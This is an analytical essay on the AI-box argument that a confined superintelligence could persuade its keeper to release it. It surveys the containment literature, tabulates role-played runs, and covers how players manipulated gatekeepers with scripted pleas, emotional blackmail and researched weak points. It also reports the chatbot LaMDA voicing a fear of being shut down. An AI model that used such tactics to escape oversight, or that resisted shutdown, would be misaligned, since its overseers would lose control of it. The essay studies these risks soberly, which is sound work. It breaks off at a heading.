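# The AI-box experiment's claim about persuasion, compared with real chatbot episodes

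## What the AI-box argument claimed

The AI-box argument concerns a proposal to keep a dangerous artificial intelligence on an isolated computer, let it exchange text only with a human keeper, and release it only when the keeper is satisfied that it is safe. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that this would fail against an AI far more intelligent than people, because the AI would talk its keeper into letting it out. He supported the argument with role-played sessions in which he took the AI's part. No machine at the time could hold such a conversation. Companies have since released chatbots that can, and since 2022 people have introduced one to a lawyer, built a computer to free one and campaigned against the retirement of another. These episodes provide some evidence for assessing the argument.

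### Boxes, oracles and language models

Boxing means keeping an AI sealed off from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to its keepers. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the boxed AI and has the power to release it. Much of building a box is ordinary computer security. A slide deck hosted by the research institute MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) lists what a container should guarantee: it runs only the code its operators want, it has no unexpected inputs or outputs, its logs are accurate, and the operators can reset it securely. None of these guarantees controls what a person does after reading the output.

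Both boxing and the objection to it predate Yudkowsky's argument. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) traces boxing to Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology who suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study their outputs and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in at home with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than the masters but no better, and can escape without their agreeing to a release, by giving advice whose consequences they fail to see.

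An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions, not to act. The entry *Oracle AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yampolskiy describes oracles ranging from a system that answers any question to a specialist that can reply only yes, no or unknown. Boxing instead restricts what an AI can reach, whatever its purpose, though the two ideas are easy to confuse because both leave a person reading text from a machine.

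Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it. A language model computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers then train it further to reply helpfully to users. The character a chatbot speaks as is called its persona. Because everything earlier in a conversation affects what comes next, the same model can speak as quite different characters to different people. So when a chatbot writes "I want to be free", the wish may belong only to the persona in that conversation. Yudkowsky had no reason to consider this in 2002, and his argument assumes a single mind at the other end of the terminal.

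### The dialogue of 2002

Yudkowsky's page opens with a short dialogue between two unnamed speakers, one who defends the box and one who doubts it. He posted the same exchange to a mailing list on 6 July 2002 (*AI-Box Experiments*) and asked readers whether it sounded familiar, so it presumably condenses arguments he had already had several times.

The defender asks why developers should not keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The doubter answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI would convince the programmers to let it out, however much security they put on the box, because "Humans are not secure." The defender cannot see how any AI could do that just by talking to someone who did not want to release it. The doubter replies that the AI would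 make the person want to release it, because a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The defender insists that there is no chance of being persuaded, since "I can always just say no", and that nothing even a transhuman could say would change that. The doubter proposes a test in which he plays the AI and pays the defender ten dollars if the AI stays in.

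Later on the page, Yudkowsky calls each of two statements a "very strong claim". The first is that a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The second is the gatekeeper's statement that he cannot imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade him once his mind is made up. The gatekeeper's statement is only about what he can imagine, so it is not the exact opposite of the first. The defender in the dialogue goes much further and says there is no chance of being persuaded.

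Much of the doubter's case rests on being unable to imagine a message that would persuade the guard, but what a person can imagine depends on their own inventiveness, and the hypothesis concerns a more inventive mind. A weak chess player can't foresee the move that will beat him, and would be foolish to conclude that no such move exists. Yudkowsky wrote "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns" when he declined to explain how he had won his own role-played sessions. The point is sound, but it only removes a reason for confidence in the guard. It gives no reason to think that the persuasive message exists, or that an AI could find it using only the guard's replies.

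The defender's better argument is that refusing takes no skill. A guard who has lost every point of a debate can still leave the box shut, whereas a chess player who has been outplayed has lost. The doubter does not dispute this, but answers that the AI would work on the guard's wish to refuse until he no longer wanted to. They disagree about whether a resolution the guard formed beforehand would survive a long conversation with something much cleverer than he is.

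The argument relies on the remark that humans are not secure, an idea from computer security. An attacker who cannot break a company's encryption may telephone an employee and ask for the password, and stronger encryption does not make the employee harder to fool. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), extends the comparison. Asked to publish the conversations, he refused, partly because he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer. Even if he was joking, the metaphor assumes too much. Nothing in the dialogue shows that people share one weakness, or that everyone has some weakness that text can exploit in an afternoon. The claim needs much more support than the common knowledge that some people give way to some messages.

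### Its scope, and its five parts

Yudkowsky's claim was narrower than many people remember, and he qualified its central sentence with "probably". It concerned a transhuman AI, whatever its purpose, and he did not use the word "oracle". He allowed that a box might hold an AI below human level, and the dialogue does not cover an AI at about human level. He also specified a guard with both the right and the means to open the box. He noted that a real AI might well escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that was a different question.

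Taken apart, the claim has five parts:

1. The AI is sealed. It has one channel, to its keepers, and no other way to affect the world.
2. It wants out. Neither speaker argues for this; both take it for granted.
3. Its guard has authority and has resolved to refuse.
4. Text alone changes the guard's mind. Bribes, threats from outside and tricks that open the box without the guard's consent do not count.
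5. This takes an AI above human level.

The two speakers disagree only about whether text could change the guard's mind. The other details are setting, and a real episode can resemble the story while lacking most of them. Strictly, the doubter says that a transhuman AI would be enough and that a box might hold something dumber. He leaves open whether anything less than a transhuman could succeed, and by playing the AI himself, Yudkowsky was betting that a human sometimes could.

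### How later writers restated it

Academic writers took up the claim from 2010 onward, mostly to argue about whether confinement could work at all, and they altered it in the process.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that researchers first create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, then explained why this "leakproof singularity" would not stay leakproof. As Yampolskiy reports, Chalmers thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", because people who use an AI, or even observe it, have already let information out. Humans would still decide whether to give the AI more access, and Chalmers sketched what it might say to them, which Yudkowsky had not done. It could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming days. A superintelligence could also work out from human psychology which messages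 would get it released. Chalmers added that an AI that had read enough human writing could do this without conversation, by modelling its observers and behaving in whatever way would lead them to open the box. He therefore wanted to keep information about people out as well as keep the AI in. (Language models, by contrast, are trained on a vast amount of human writing.) Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but he still recommended virtual worlds for earlier, weaker systems.

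*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) extended the discussion to oracles, AIs that do nothing in the world except answer questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. It treated social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaching security, as a problem alongside the physical security of the machine. Closing the communication channel to prevent persuasion would also block the answers, which are the whole reason for building an oracle.

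One response is to restrict communication with the AI. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a confinement protocol that would limit people to "safe questions", because open-ended ones invite social engineering. He hoped only that it might delay the harm. A year later, he wrote that Yudkowsky's role-played runs had "demonstrated" that human-level intelligence is sufficient to escape from a box. If so, the intelligence threshold in the 2002 dialogue was too high. But a handful of games with secret transcripts cannot demonstrate this, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

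Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the book says developers can limit what an AI is able to do or shape what it wants, and boxing is one of four ways of limiting it. Another is stunting, which means deliberately keeping the AI less capable, and so below Yudkowsky's threshold. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, reports that Bostrom thought it hard to stunt an AI by the right amount, so that it stays useful but can't improve itself beyond anyone's control. On persuasion, he stayed close to the 2002 wording. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, he warns that a superintelligence might find ways to trick its gatekeepers, and that human beings are not secure systems. The word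 "trick" also covers the helpful advice Vinge described, which would not have counted as a win under Yudkowsky's rules.

By 2016, the researchers who took the AI-box claim most seriously wanted to do without the gatekeeper's chat. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses how to test an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, before anyone relies on it. It includes the manipulation of human operators among the dangers and concludes that past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with the system. Babcock made the same point in slides at MIRI, arguing that a superintelligence should do at least as well as the humans who have won the experiment as the AI, if it can have a conversation with a human.

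Some arguments against boxes don't depend on persuasion. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the theory of computation to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Such a checker would have to handle a program that carries out an arbitrary calculation and then does harm if the calculation finishes. A correct verdict would reveal whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine that. This result has no bearing on whether a guard would be persuaded to release an AI, so boxes could be unworkable for this sort of reason even if the claim about persuasion is false.

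The passages about persuasion give no numerical probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote "probably", and Chalmers expressed near-certainty. The years these writers gave were for the arrival of the machine. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Yampolskiy reported a common conjecture of 20 to 200 years for a machine that matches people at every task. Neither is a forecast that a guard will open a box, so no deadline has passed that would count against the claim.

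### What would count as evidence

Whether the sealed-box premise holds depends on what a system could reach when people first talked to it. If developers keep their most capable systems behind a single text channel, the situation described in 2002 exists and the claim about persuasion applies. If they routinely connect those systems to the public and the internet, the premise is false. The claim about persuasion could still be true, but it would matter less, because an AI that is already outside does not need to persuade anyone to release it. Similarly, an AI that escaped through a software flaw would show that a box can fail, but would be little evidence about whether guards can be persuaded.

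It is harder to observe whether an AI wants to get out. The human text that a program is trained to continue includes many stories about captive machines, so a plea for freedom may just be the most likely next line. Better evidence would be a system that works toward release when no one has raised the subject, does so with many different users, and takes steps to get out when it has the means. If the wish appears only after a user asks about it, or disappears when the persona changes, that is evidence against the AI wanting to get out.

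The gatekeeper's state of mind before the conversation matters, as do the powers that go with the job. Hal Finney, a reader whose suggestion Yudkowsky printed, wanted third parties to question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and present him with the reasons for keeping the AI in, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Few real episodes will have such a record, but it is often possible to tell whether someone started out opposed, indifferent or sympathetic, and whether that person could have released anything. A sympathetic user with no power to release an AI may act on a chatbot's behalf without being a gatekeeper in the 2002 sense.

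One well-documented case of a resolved guard who received only text messages and opened the box would refute the defender's "no chance", at least for that guard, but no number of refusals could strictly refute the doubter, who can always say that a cleverer AI would have found the words. Refusals are still some evidence for the defender, and stronger evidence if guards keep refusing as AI systems become more persuasive. Experiments that measure shifts of opinion bear on the question indirectly, since changing a mild view about taxes is very different from overturning a commitment that someone has been told in advance to defend.

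The threshold could be too high or too low. If human players or systems well below human level can persuade determined guards to let them out, Yudkowsky conceded too much about weaker AI, and the danger begins earlier than he allowed. If determined guards still refuse a system that persuades people better than any human can, then superhuman skill at persuasion is not enough, and anyone defending the claim has to explain what else a transhuman mind would add. The dialogue would fit best with weaker systems failing repeatedly and AI succeeding once it passes the human level.

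## The role-played experiments from 2002 to 2024

Yudkowsky tested his claim by playing the AI against people who disagreed with him. In a run of the AI-box experiment, one person (the AI player) speaks for the boxed AI over a text channel, and another plays the gatekeeper. In July 2002 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the gatekeepers in the first two runs had both let him out.

A subscriber, Michael Wiik, asked what such a game could prove. Yudkowsky answered that it was meant to prove wrong the people who could not imagine being persuaded. The runs serve this modest aim better than they support the larger claim about transhuman minds. If someone is sure that no words could persuade him, and another human then persuades him in an evening, he learns that his certainty was unreliable.

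### The rules and what they are for

Before the first two runs, the players agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second run. He says he had already followed the AI player's half voluntarily, and wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half beforehand.

The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation for at least two hours and may not go off and listen to music. Without this rule, the gatekeeper could win by not reading, and the experiment would not test persuasion. The AI player cannot lose before the two hours have passed, and may continue afterwards for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. The gatekeeper can't threaten to destroy the hardware at the first plea for freedom, at least until the two hours have passed. Nor can the gatekeeper stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI player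 can announce that the week has passed.

The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but may not offer real money to the person playing the gatekeeper or arrange for anyone else to pay or threaten that person. Otherwise a run would only show how much money it took to persuade someone. In the standard version, the only real payment is the "handicap", Yudkowsky's term for a sum the AI player owes if the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out.

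The gatekeeper must also release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan gift, such as a blueprint for a tiny factory or a supposedly one-way internet connection, does not count either, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. These rules make the game harder for the AI player than escape would be for a real AI, and they keep the test on the disputed question of whether the gatekeeper's mind can be changed.

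A single gatekeeper has both the right and the power to open the box. He may raise objections from imaginary friends, which the AI player must answer, but he may not consult real friends or insist that the AI persuade a committee. The rules therefore exclude a second opinion, which is probably the first safeguard any organisation would add.

Under the rules, the AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper carries out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here it is", and both treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the gatekeeper finds. A human player can't produce a cure, and Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The AI player can also specify how the AI was built. These rules give the AI player a great deal of control over whether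 the AI looks safe.

In return, the gatekeeper can grant that the cure works and still refuse to release the AI. He can give no reasons, argue illogically or drop out of character. He has the last word in disputes about the rules, and a release counts only when he announces it himself. Yudkowsky did not intend the contest to be fair. He wrote that if one side has no chance of winning, that is a legitimate answer to the question.

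### Yudkowsky's own runs

Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with $10 at stake. David McFadzean followed in July, for $20. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but, as Yudkowsky recalled, said this was not proof. He still could not imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to make him open the box. He opened it after the two-hour minimum had passed. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole conversation lasted around four hours, so McFadzean kept talking for about two hours after he was free to leave.

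Yudkowsky later played three more runs, which he described in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. A gatekeeper who gave in during these runs would lose a good deal of money, so Yudkowsky first checked that the players could afford it. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has said nothing about his methods except that there was no clever trick, he bribed nobody, and he "just did it the hard way."

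The change in results suggests that the stakes may have mattered. The one gatekeeper who gave in at high stakes later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to hold out. That may be right, but the gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky said his policy was to play only against people who really advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. He thought the high-stakes gatekeepers were merely curious, and he played them because the money tempted him. Three runs are too few to separate the effect of the stakes from that of the people.

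### Later players

Justin Corwin ran by far the longest series. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page, he played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached, whereas Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The page says that both men were let out in many of their games but not all, and does not give the number for Corwin.

A reader's comment on a later player's report gives a more specific figure of 25 releases out of 26. The reader recalled a series in which everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who called artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point. The reader also recalled that unfriendly AI characters got out faster, on average, than honest ones. Another commenter thought this was Corwin's series. The first reader called the memory "extremely fallible",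 so the figure is hearsay. The result would be remarkable if true, but its significance would depend heavily on whether the gatekeepers had any firm reason at the start to keep an AI locked up.

The best-described runs are those of the LessWrong user Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013, against a gatekeeper known as MixedNuts or Leotal, who held out for six hours. That September he reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but he had played the AI in only one. In the other he was the gatekeeper, and after 80 minutes he persuaded his opponent, Fjoelsvider, who believed that escape was easy, to stay in the box.

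Tuxedage won as the AI against SoundLogic, who had played gatekeeper before and won every time. SoundLogic paid $20 for the game and another $40 when he lost. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to respond properly to what the AI wrote and could not do anything else at the same time. He had researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality, partly through other people, and written a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for only seven or eight. He delivered them quickly so that SoundLogic could not consider any carefully, and compared the method to speed chess.

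When asked later whether he stood by his decision, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He described it as something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which had lasted quite a while. His change of mind offers little reassurance about boxing, since an AI needs to be let out only once. But it suggests that Tuxedage overwhelmed his judgement for an evening without giving him a reason he would accept the next day.

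The win brought Tuxedage many challengers, and he took the two who offered the most money. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 more for letting him out. The first, Alexei, had complained that it was "not that hard to say no!" He worried that the AI player could win too easily by inventing facts, such as by declaring that its builders had taken every imaginable safety precaution, so he and Tuxedage agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts instead. Alexei held out for two and a half hours and said he had come close to losing a couple of times. He believed he would have lost under the usual rule.

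The second challenger, who remained anonymous, lasted five hours. He had read Tuxedage's earlier reports, guessed how heavily Tuxedage relied on scripts, and misled him into wasting effort on the wrong attacks. Tuxedage had put his chance of winning at 90 per cent against Alexei and 85 per cent against the anonymous player. He later beat another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. This seems to include his win as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins and three losses as the AI.

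Two further reports describe games with opposite outcomes. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* recounts an AI player's loss to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes being certain of beating a housemate, Ra, who played the AI. They sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text, with no money at stake. After about four hours, Datawitch typed the message releasing the AI, exhausted and hardly able to believe it.

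| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released after about 4 hours |
| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | Not given | Many released, not all |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Unnamed | Thousands of dollars | Released |
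| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Unnamed | Thousands of dollars | Refused |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Unnamed | Thousands of dollars | Refused |
| Not given | MileyCyrus and Dorikka (roles not given) | | Not given | Log published; outcome not listed |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not given | Refused for 6 hours |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None mentioned | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more if released | Released |
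| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 more if released | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 more if released | Refused |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not given | Released |
| Not given | Author of the "frustrating" report | Anonymous | Not given | Refused |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released after about 4 hours |

### Why the table gives no success rate

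The table can't give a useful estimate of the release rate, because the result depends too much on one reader's uncertain memory of Corwin's series. Without that series and the log that has no listed outcome, the table has 6 releases in 13 runs, a little under half. Adding Corwin's 26 runs, with the number of releases the reader remembered, brings the total to 31 releases in 39 runs, or about four in five.

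There is no reason to think the table is complete. Nobody has to report a run, and one in which the gatekeeper keeps refusing until time runs out is dull to read about. The table has no entries for SoundLogic's earlier wins as gatekeeper. A commenter on Datawitch's report raised the same problem, having won as gatekeeper and thought the result too predictable to write up. Another remembered easily beating a friend in about 2015. Wins by AI players can also go unnoticed. Tuxedage at first believed that only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, then added a link to another win.

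Yudkowsky's own record was incomplete for years. His page lists only two of his five runs, both wins, because he never got round to adding the others. A reader would think he had won every time, when he had won three. He published the losses elsewhere without being pressed, which counts in favour of his honesty.

The players also chose one another. Corwin approached his gatekeepers. Most other gatekeepers volunteered, often because they wanted to find out how anyone could lose, and Tuxedage selected some of his by auction. The rules also varied. Alexei's change removed one of the AI player's main powers, and the change Tuxedage made before playing SoundLogic removed one of the gatekeeper's easiest defences. Yudkowsky considered the results anecdotal evidence, and nothing later players did has made them stronger than that.

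### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret mainly because he thought readers would say that the arguments would not have convinced them. He wrote that readers who did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them. This reasoning has some merit, since Tuxedage said that a high proportion of his arguments were tailored to SoundLogic, and a reader with other weak points might well find them unconvincing.

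Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the runs. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread begun by Byzantine Laser on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a scientist doubted that the runs had taken place, because only the players vouched for them and two accounts might belong to one person. The scientist added that anyone who feared an AI persuading its guards should want the method known. Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, though they might be mistaken or biased. He wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it with full transcripts, with passages blacked out if necessary.

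Widespread fraud seems unlikely. Several AI players have reported their own defeats, and Tuxedage let former opponents read two of his logs. MixedNuts confirmed that the SoundLogic game followed the rules, and Alexei confirmed the same of the five-hour game. Their confirmations are some evidence, although these readers belonged to the same small community.

The larger loss is that outsiders cannot tell why a gatekeeper gave in. One commenter on Datawitch's report suspected that gatekeepers sometimes want the AI to win so that people will take AI safety more seriously. The rules forbid bribes, but they do not clearly forbid an AI player from appealing to this wish. A real AI could hardly use the same appeal, so a release obtained this way would be almost no evidence about real boxes. Another commenter proposed that a trusted reader answer a few questions about each log, including whether this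 had been the motive. Outsiders would learn far more from those answers than from confirmation that the players had followed the rules, and the players would lose little privacy.

One of the two players in Datawitch's game gave a different reason for secrecy: the player had said things that should not appear in public, and the conversation would probably have been different without privacy. Another commenter pointed out that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong incentive to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the one who let the AI out. Both points are probably true, but the second makes the secret version a worse model of real containment. A real gatekeeper would presumably work with logs that colleagues could read and would expect blame for a bad decision, and the secret version removes that pressure.

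### What the gatekeepers were defending

Two days after the July 2002 announcement, Hal Finney replied to Yudkowsky that he would never have believed such a change of mind possible in two hours. He asked why the gatekeepers, who said they were firmly committed, had wanted to keep the AI in at all, and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed interviewing the gatekeeper publicly before each run. Yudkowsky found the point very interesting and promised to suggest an interview next time, but he did not mention one in his account of the three later runs.

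The questions Tuxedage asked his gatekeepers before and after each game are the closest thing to Finney's proposal. The gatekeepers' answers show that they did not hold the position Yudkowsky had set out to refute. Before playing, SoundLogic put the chance that an oracle would beat him at 30 per cent, the anonymous gatekeeper said 50 per cent, and Alexei said 99 per cent. They doubted instead that a human could beat them. Alexei already agreed with the doubter in the 2002 dialogue, so his game could test only his confidence that he could resist Tuxedage.

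Every gatekeeper also knew there was no AI. A commenter asked Datawitch how releasing Ra could show anything about what Datawitch would do when facing a probably malign superintelligence. The objection is serious, but the pretense weakens both the gatekeeper's reasons to refuse and the AI player's offers. Opening an imaginary box harms nobody, so a real guard would have more reason to refuse. But a real guard might also feel strongly drawn to a real cure, whereas no patient recovers when a gatekeeper gives in during the game. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and repeating the game would not reveal it.

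Higher stakes would at least test whether gatekeepers give in because they lose little by doing so. In the same discussion, a reader offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking between $10,000 and $100,000 of their own money, and predicted that nobody would accept. One person declined, expecting to lose, but guessed that a successful strategy would look like an investment pitch, since pitches are what usually get people to part with that much money. People do sometimes hand over large sums after a conversation, but they usually expect something in return, which the rules prevent the AI player from offering.

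Other variants would test whether it matters that the gatekeeper has no colleagues. In the discussion Yudkowsky had started, Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, suggested involving a committee or an audience, and using a scenario that gave the gatekeepers a stronger motive to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky's page lists several committee versions. In one, the AI may speak privately to any member, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Yudkowsky left these versions for other people to try.

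### The comparison with prisoners

Prisons offer a real case of people who want to get out and can talk to their guards. Arenamontanus, who credited the idea to a colleague, observed that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get free this way. A commenter on Datawitch's report also said that prisoners and staff constantly play something like the AI-box game, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another commenter replied with examples of escapes, including a hospital patient who had slipped away from an escort. But evading a guard is different from persuading one, so these examples don't undermine the comparison.

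Arenamontanus attributed the difference to the system around the guard. A jail can punish disloyal staff and check their decisions, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person. Others in the thread added that a guard who sympathises with a prisoner still has to get him past colleagues who have never spoken to him, and that a prison psychologist can talk to inmates all day without holding the keys. Yudkowsky's protocol removes these safeguards by giving one person sole authority. If the explanation is right, the runs show only that nobody should build a box with a single gatekeeper.

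Prisons give a reason to doubt that the AI players' wins would carry over to a real box, even one holding an AI of merely human ability. If ordinary people can persuade a determined guard to release them in an evening, prisoners with years to try should manage it more often than they seem to. The likeliest reasons they don't are that guards take the consequences seriously and rarely have the power to release anyone alone, and both conditions were missing from the games. Prisoners are not superhuman, and Arenamontanus conceded that prison-style security might not hold against a machine far cleverer than its keepers. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the claim about transhuman AI, but it does apply to the games, because Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and Ra were not superhuman either.

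### From a human player to a transhuman AI

Researchers have sometimes treated the runs as stronger evidence than they are. A footnote in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) reports that the oracle player succeeded surprisingly often in informal experiments. The paper then builds a mathematical model of an oracle whose goal is to escape, and assumes that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. That assumption is reasonable for a safety design, which should plan for the worst, but it is what the two speakers disputed in 2002, and the runs do not establish it.

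The usual inference from the runs is that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper, a mind that is better at everything can too. Datawitch added that the human playing the AI is at a disadvantage, because the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while a real one might face the AI every working day, and because the player cannot escape by other means. Datawitch thought wins under these conditions were at least weak evidence about a superintelligence.

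"Weak" is about right, because a human player has some advantages that a boxed AI may lack. Ra lived with the gatekeeper, and Tuxedage collected information about his opponents before playing them. An AI whose keepers had withheld information about themselves, as Chalmers advised, would have to learn about them through the conversation. It might learn very fast, but that would be a different skill from the one the human players used. The gatekeepers also knew they were typing to someone harmless, whereas a transhuman AI would have to overcome a suspicion that no AI player has faced.

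The refusals provide little evidence about a transhuman AI, but they count against the idea of a "human root password". Tuxedage studied his opponents and prepared scripts, but still lost more often than he won. He concluded that there is no easy, universal trigger for controlling people, only difficult ones that vary from person to person.

The runs show most clearly how badly people predict their own resistance. SoundLogic at first gave Tuxedage a 1 per cent chance of winning, raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about his previous games, and lost. Datawitch had thought defeat impossible. Alexei began at 2 per cent and won, but said afterwards that his failure to think of a persuasive argument had been a terrible way to estimate the odds. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to respect the unknown unknowns.

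After their games, the same gatekeepers seem to have made the opposite mistake and overestimated Tuxedage's chances. SoundLogic and the anonymous player put his chance of winning against an average person at 90 per cent, and Alexei put it at 80. By the time the last of them answered, Tuxedage had won one game in four as the AI, though against people who had come prepared to resist him. He himself wondered whether he had been lucky, and whether gatekeepers who had paid hundreds of dollars to play were persuading themselves that it had been worth it.

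## The 2022 LaMDA affair

Twenty years after the first AI-box runs, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine decided that the chatbot he was testing, which ran on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), was a person. He argued on its behalf and lost his job. In the AI-box runs a person had played the AI, but LaMDA was a real system, and Lemoine faced real consequences for siding with it. He also published a long transcript, which Yudkowsky never did, and reporters questioned both Lemoine and Google.

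### The system and its tester

LaMDA was Google's system for building chatbots on its most advanced language models. Google had presented it in 2021 and planned to use it in products from Search to Google Assistant (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, The Washington Post). According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, developers trained it by hiring people to rate its replies for how sensible, specific, interesting and safe they were. The model learned to predict those ratings and sent the reply with the highest predicted scores. None of the four ratings measured truth, though the developers also trained the model to look up facts with an external search system.

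The same system could adopt many personas. One version, called Dino, could be a "Happy T-Rex" or a "Grumpy T-Rex". Google did not want LaMDA to play a murderer, and when Lemoine tried to make it do so, he only got it to play an actor who had played one on television.

Lemoine was 41 and had spent seven years at Google, mostly on search. He had moved to the company's Responsible AI group because he wanted work with a clearer public benefit, and in autumn 2021 he signed up to test whether LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful language. He described his method in Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024). He had LaMDA continue a story about a man asking a bank for a loan, then changed the man's age or race to see whether the story turned out differently. He also asked it to play a religious official in various countries and name its religion. For Israel, where he thought any answer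 would show bias, LaMDA chose "the one true religion, the Jedi order". Lemoine believed it was using humour to defuse a question that made it uncomfortable.

Lemoine's job was to look for bias in LaMDA, while other staff checked whether it would give out dangerous information. Nobody had asked him to guard the system or decide whether to release it.

### How LaMDA changed his mind

Lemoine, who is also a Christian mystic priest, kept talking to LaMDA about religion out of personal interest. "Then one day it told me it had a soul", he is quoted as saying in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). When LaMDA brought up its rights and personhood, he pressed it further.

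One exchange concerned science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless a human orders otherwise or doing so would harm a human. Lemoine objected that the law seemed to describe mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler is a slave, and what the difference is. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it did not need money because it was an AI. Tiku reported that LaMDA changed Lemoine's mind about the law, and Lemoine said its awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

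This is the affair's clearest case of LaMDA's text changing someone's belief. LaMDA's answer is a weak argument, since a servant who needs no wages may still be a slave if he cannot leave. Lemoine seems to have changed his mind mainly because of what he thought the answer revealed about LaMDA. The opinion he gave up also concerned only a fictional rule.

In March 2022 Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of. It described "a very deep fear of being turned off", and when he asked whether that would be like death, it replied that it would be exactly like death. It also objected to being "an expendable tool". *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) reports that Lemoine said LaMDA wanted researchers to seek its consent before experimenting on it, to be treated as an employee, and to learn transcendental meditation.

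### What Lemoine did

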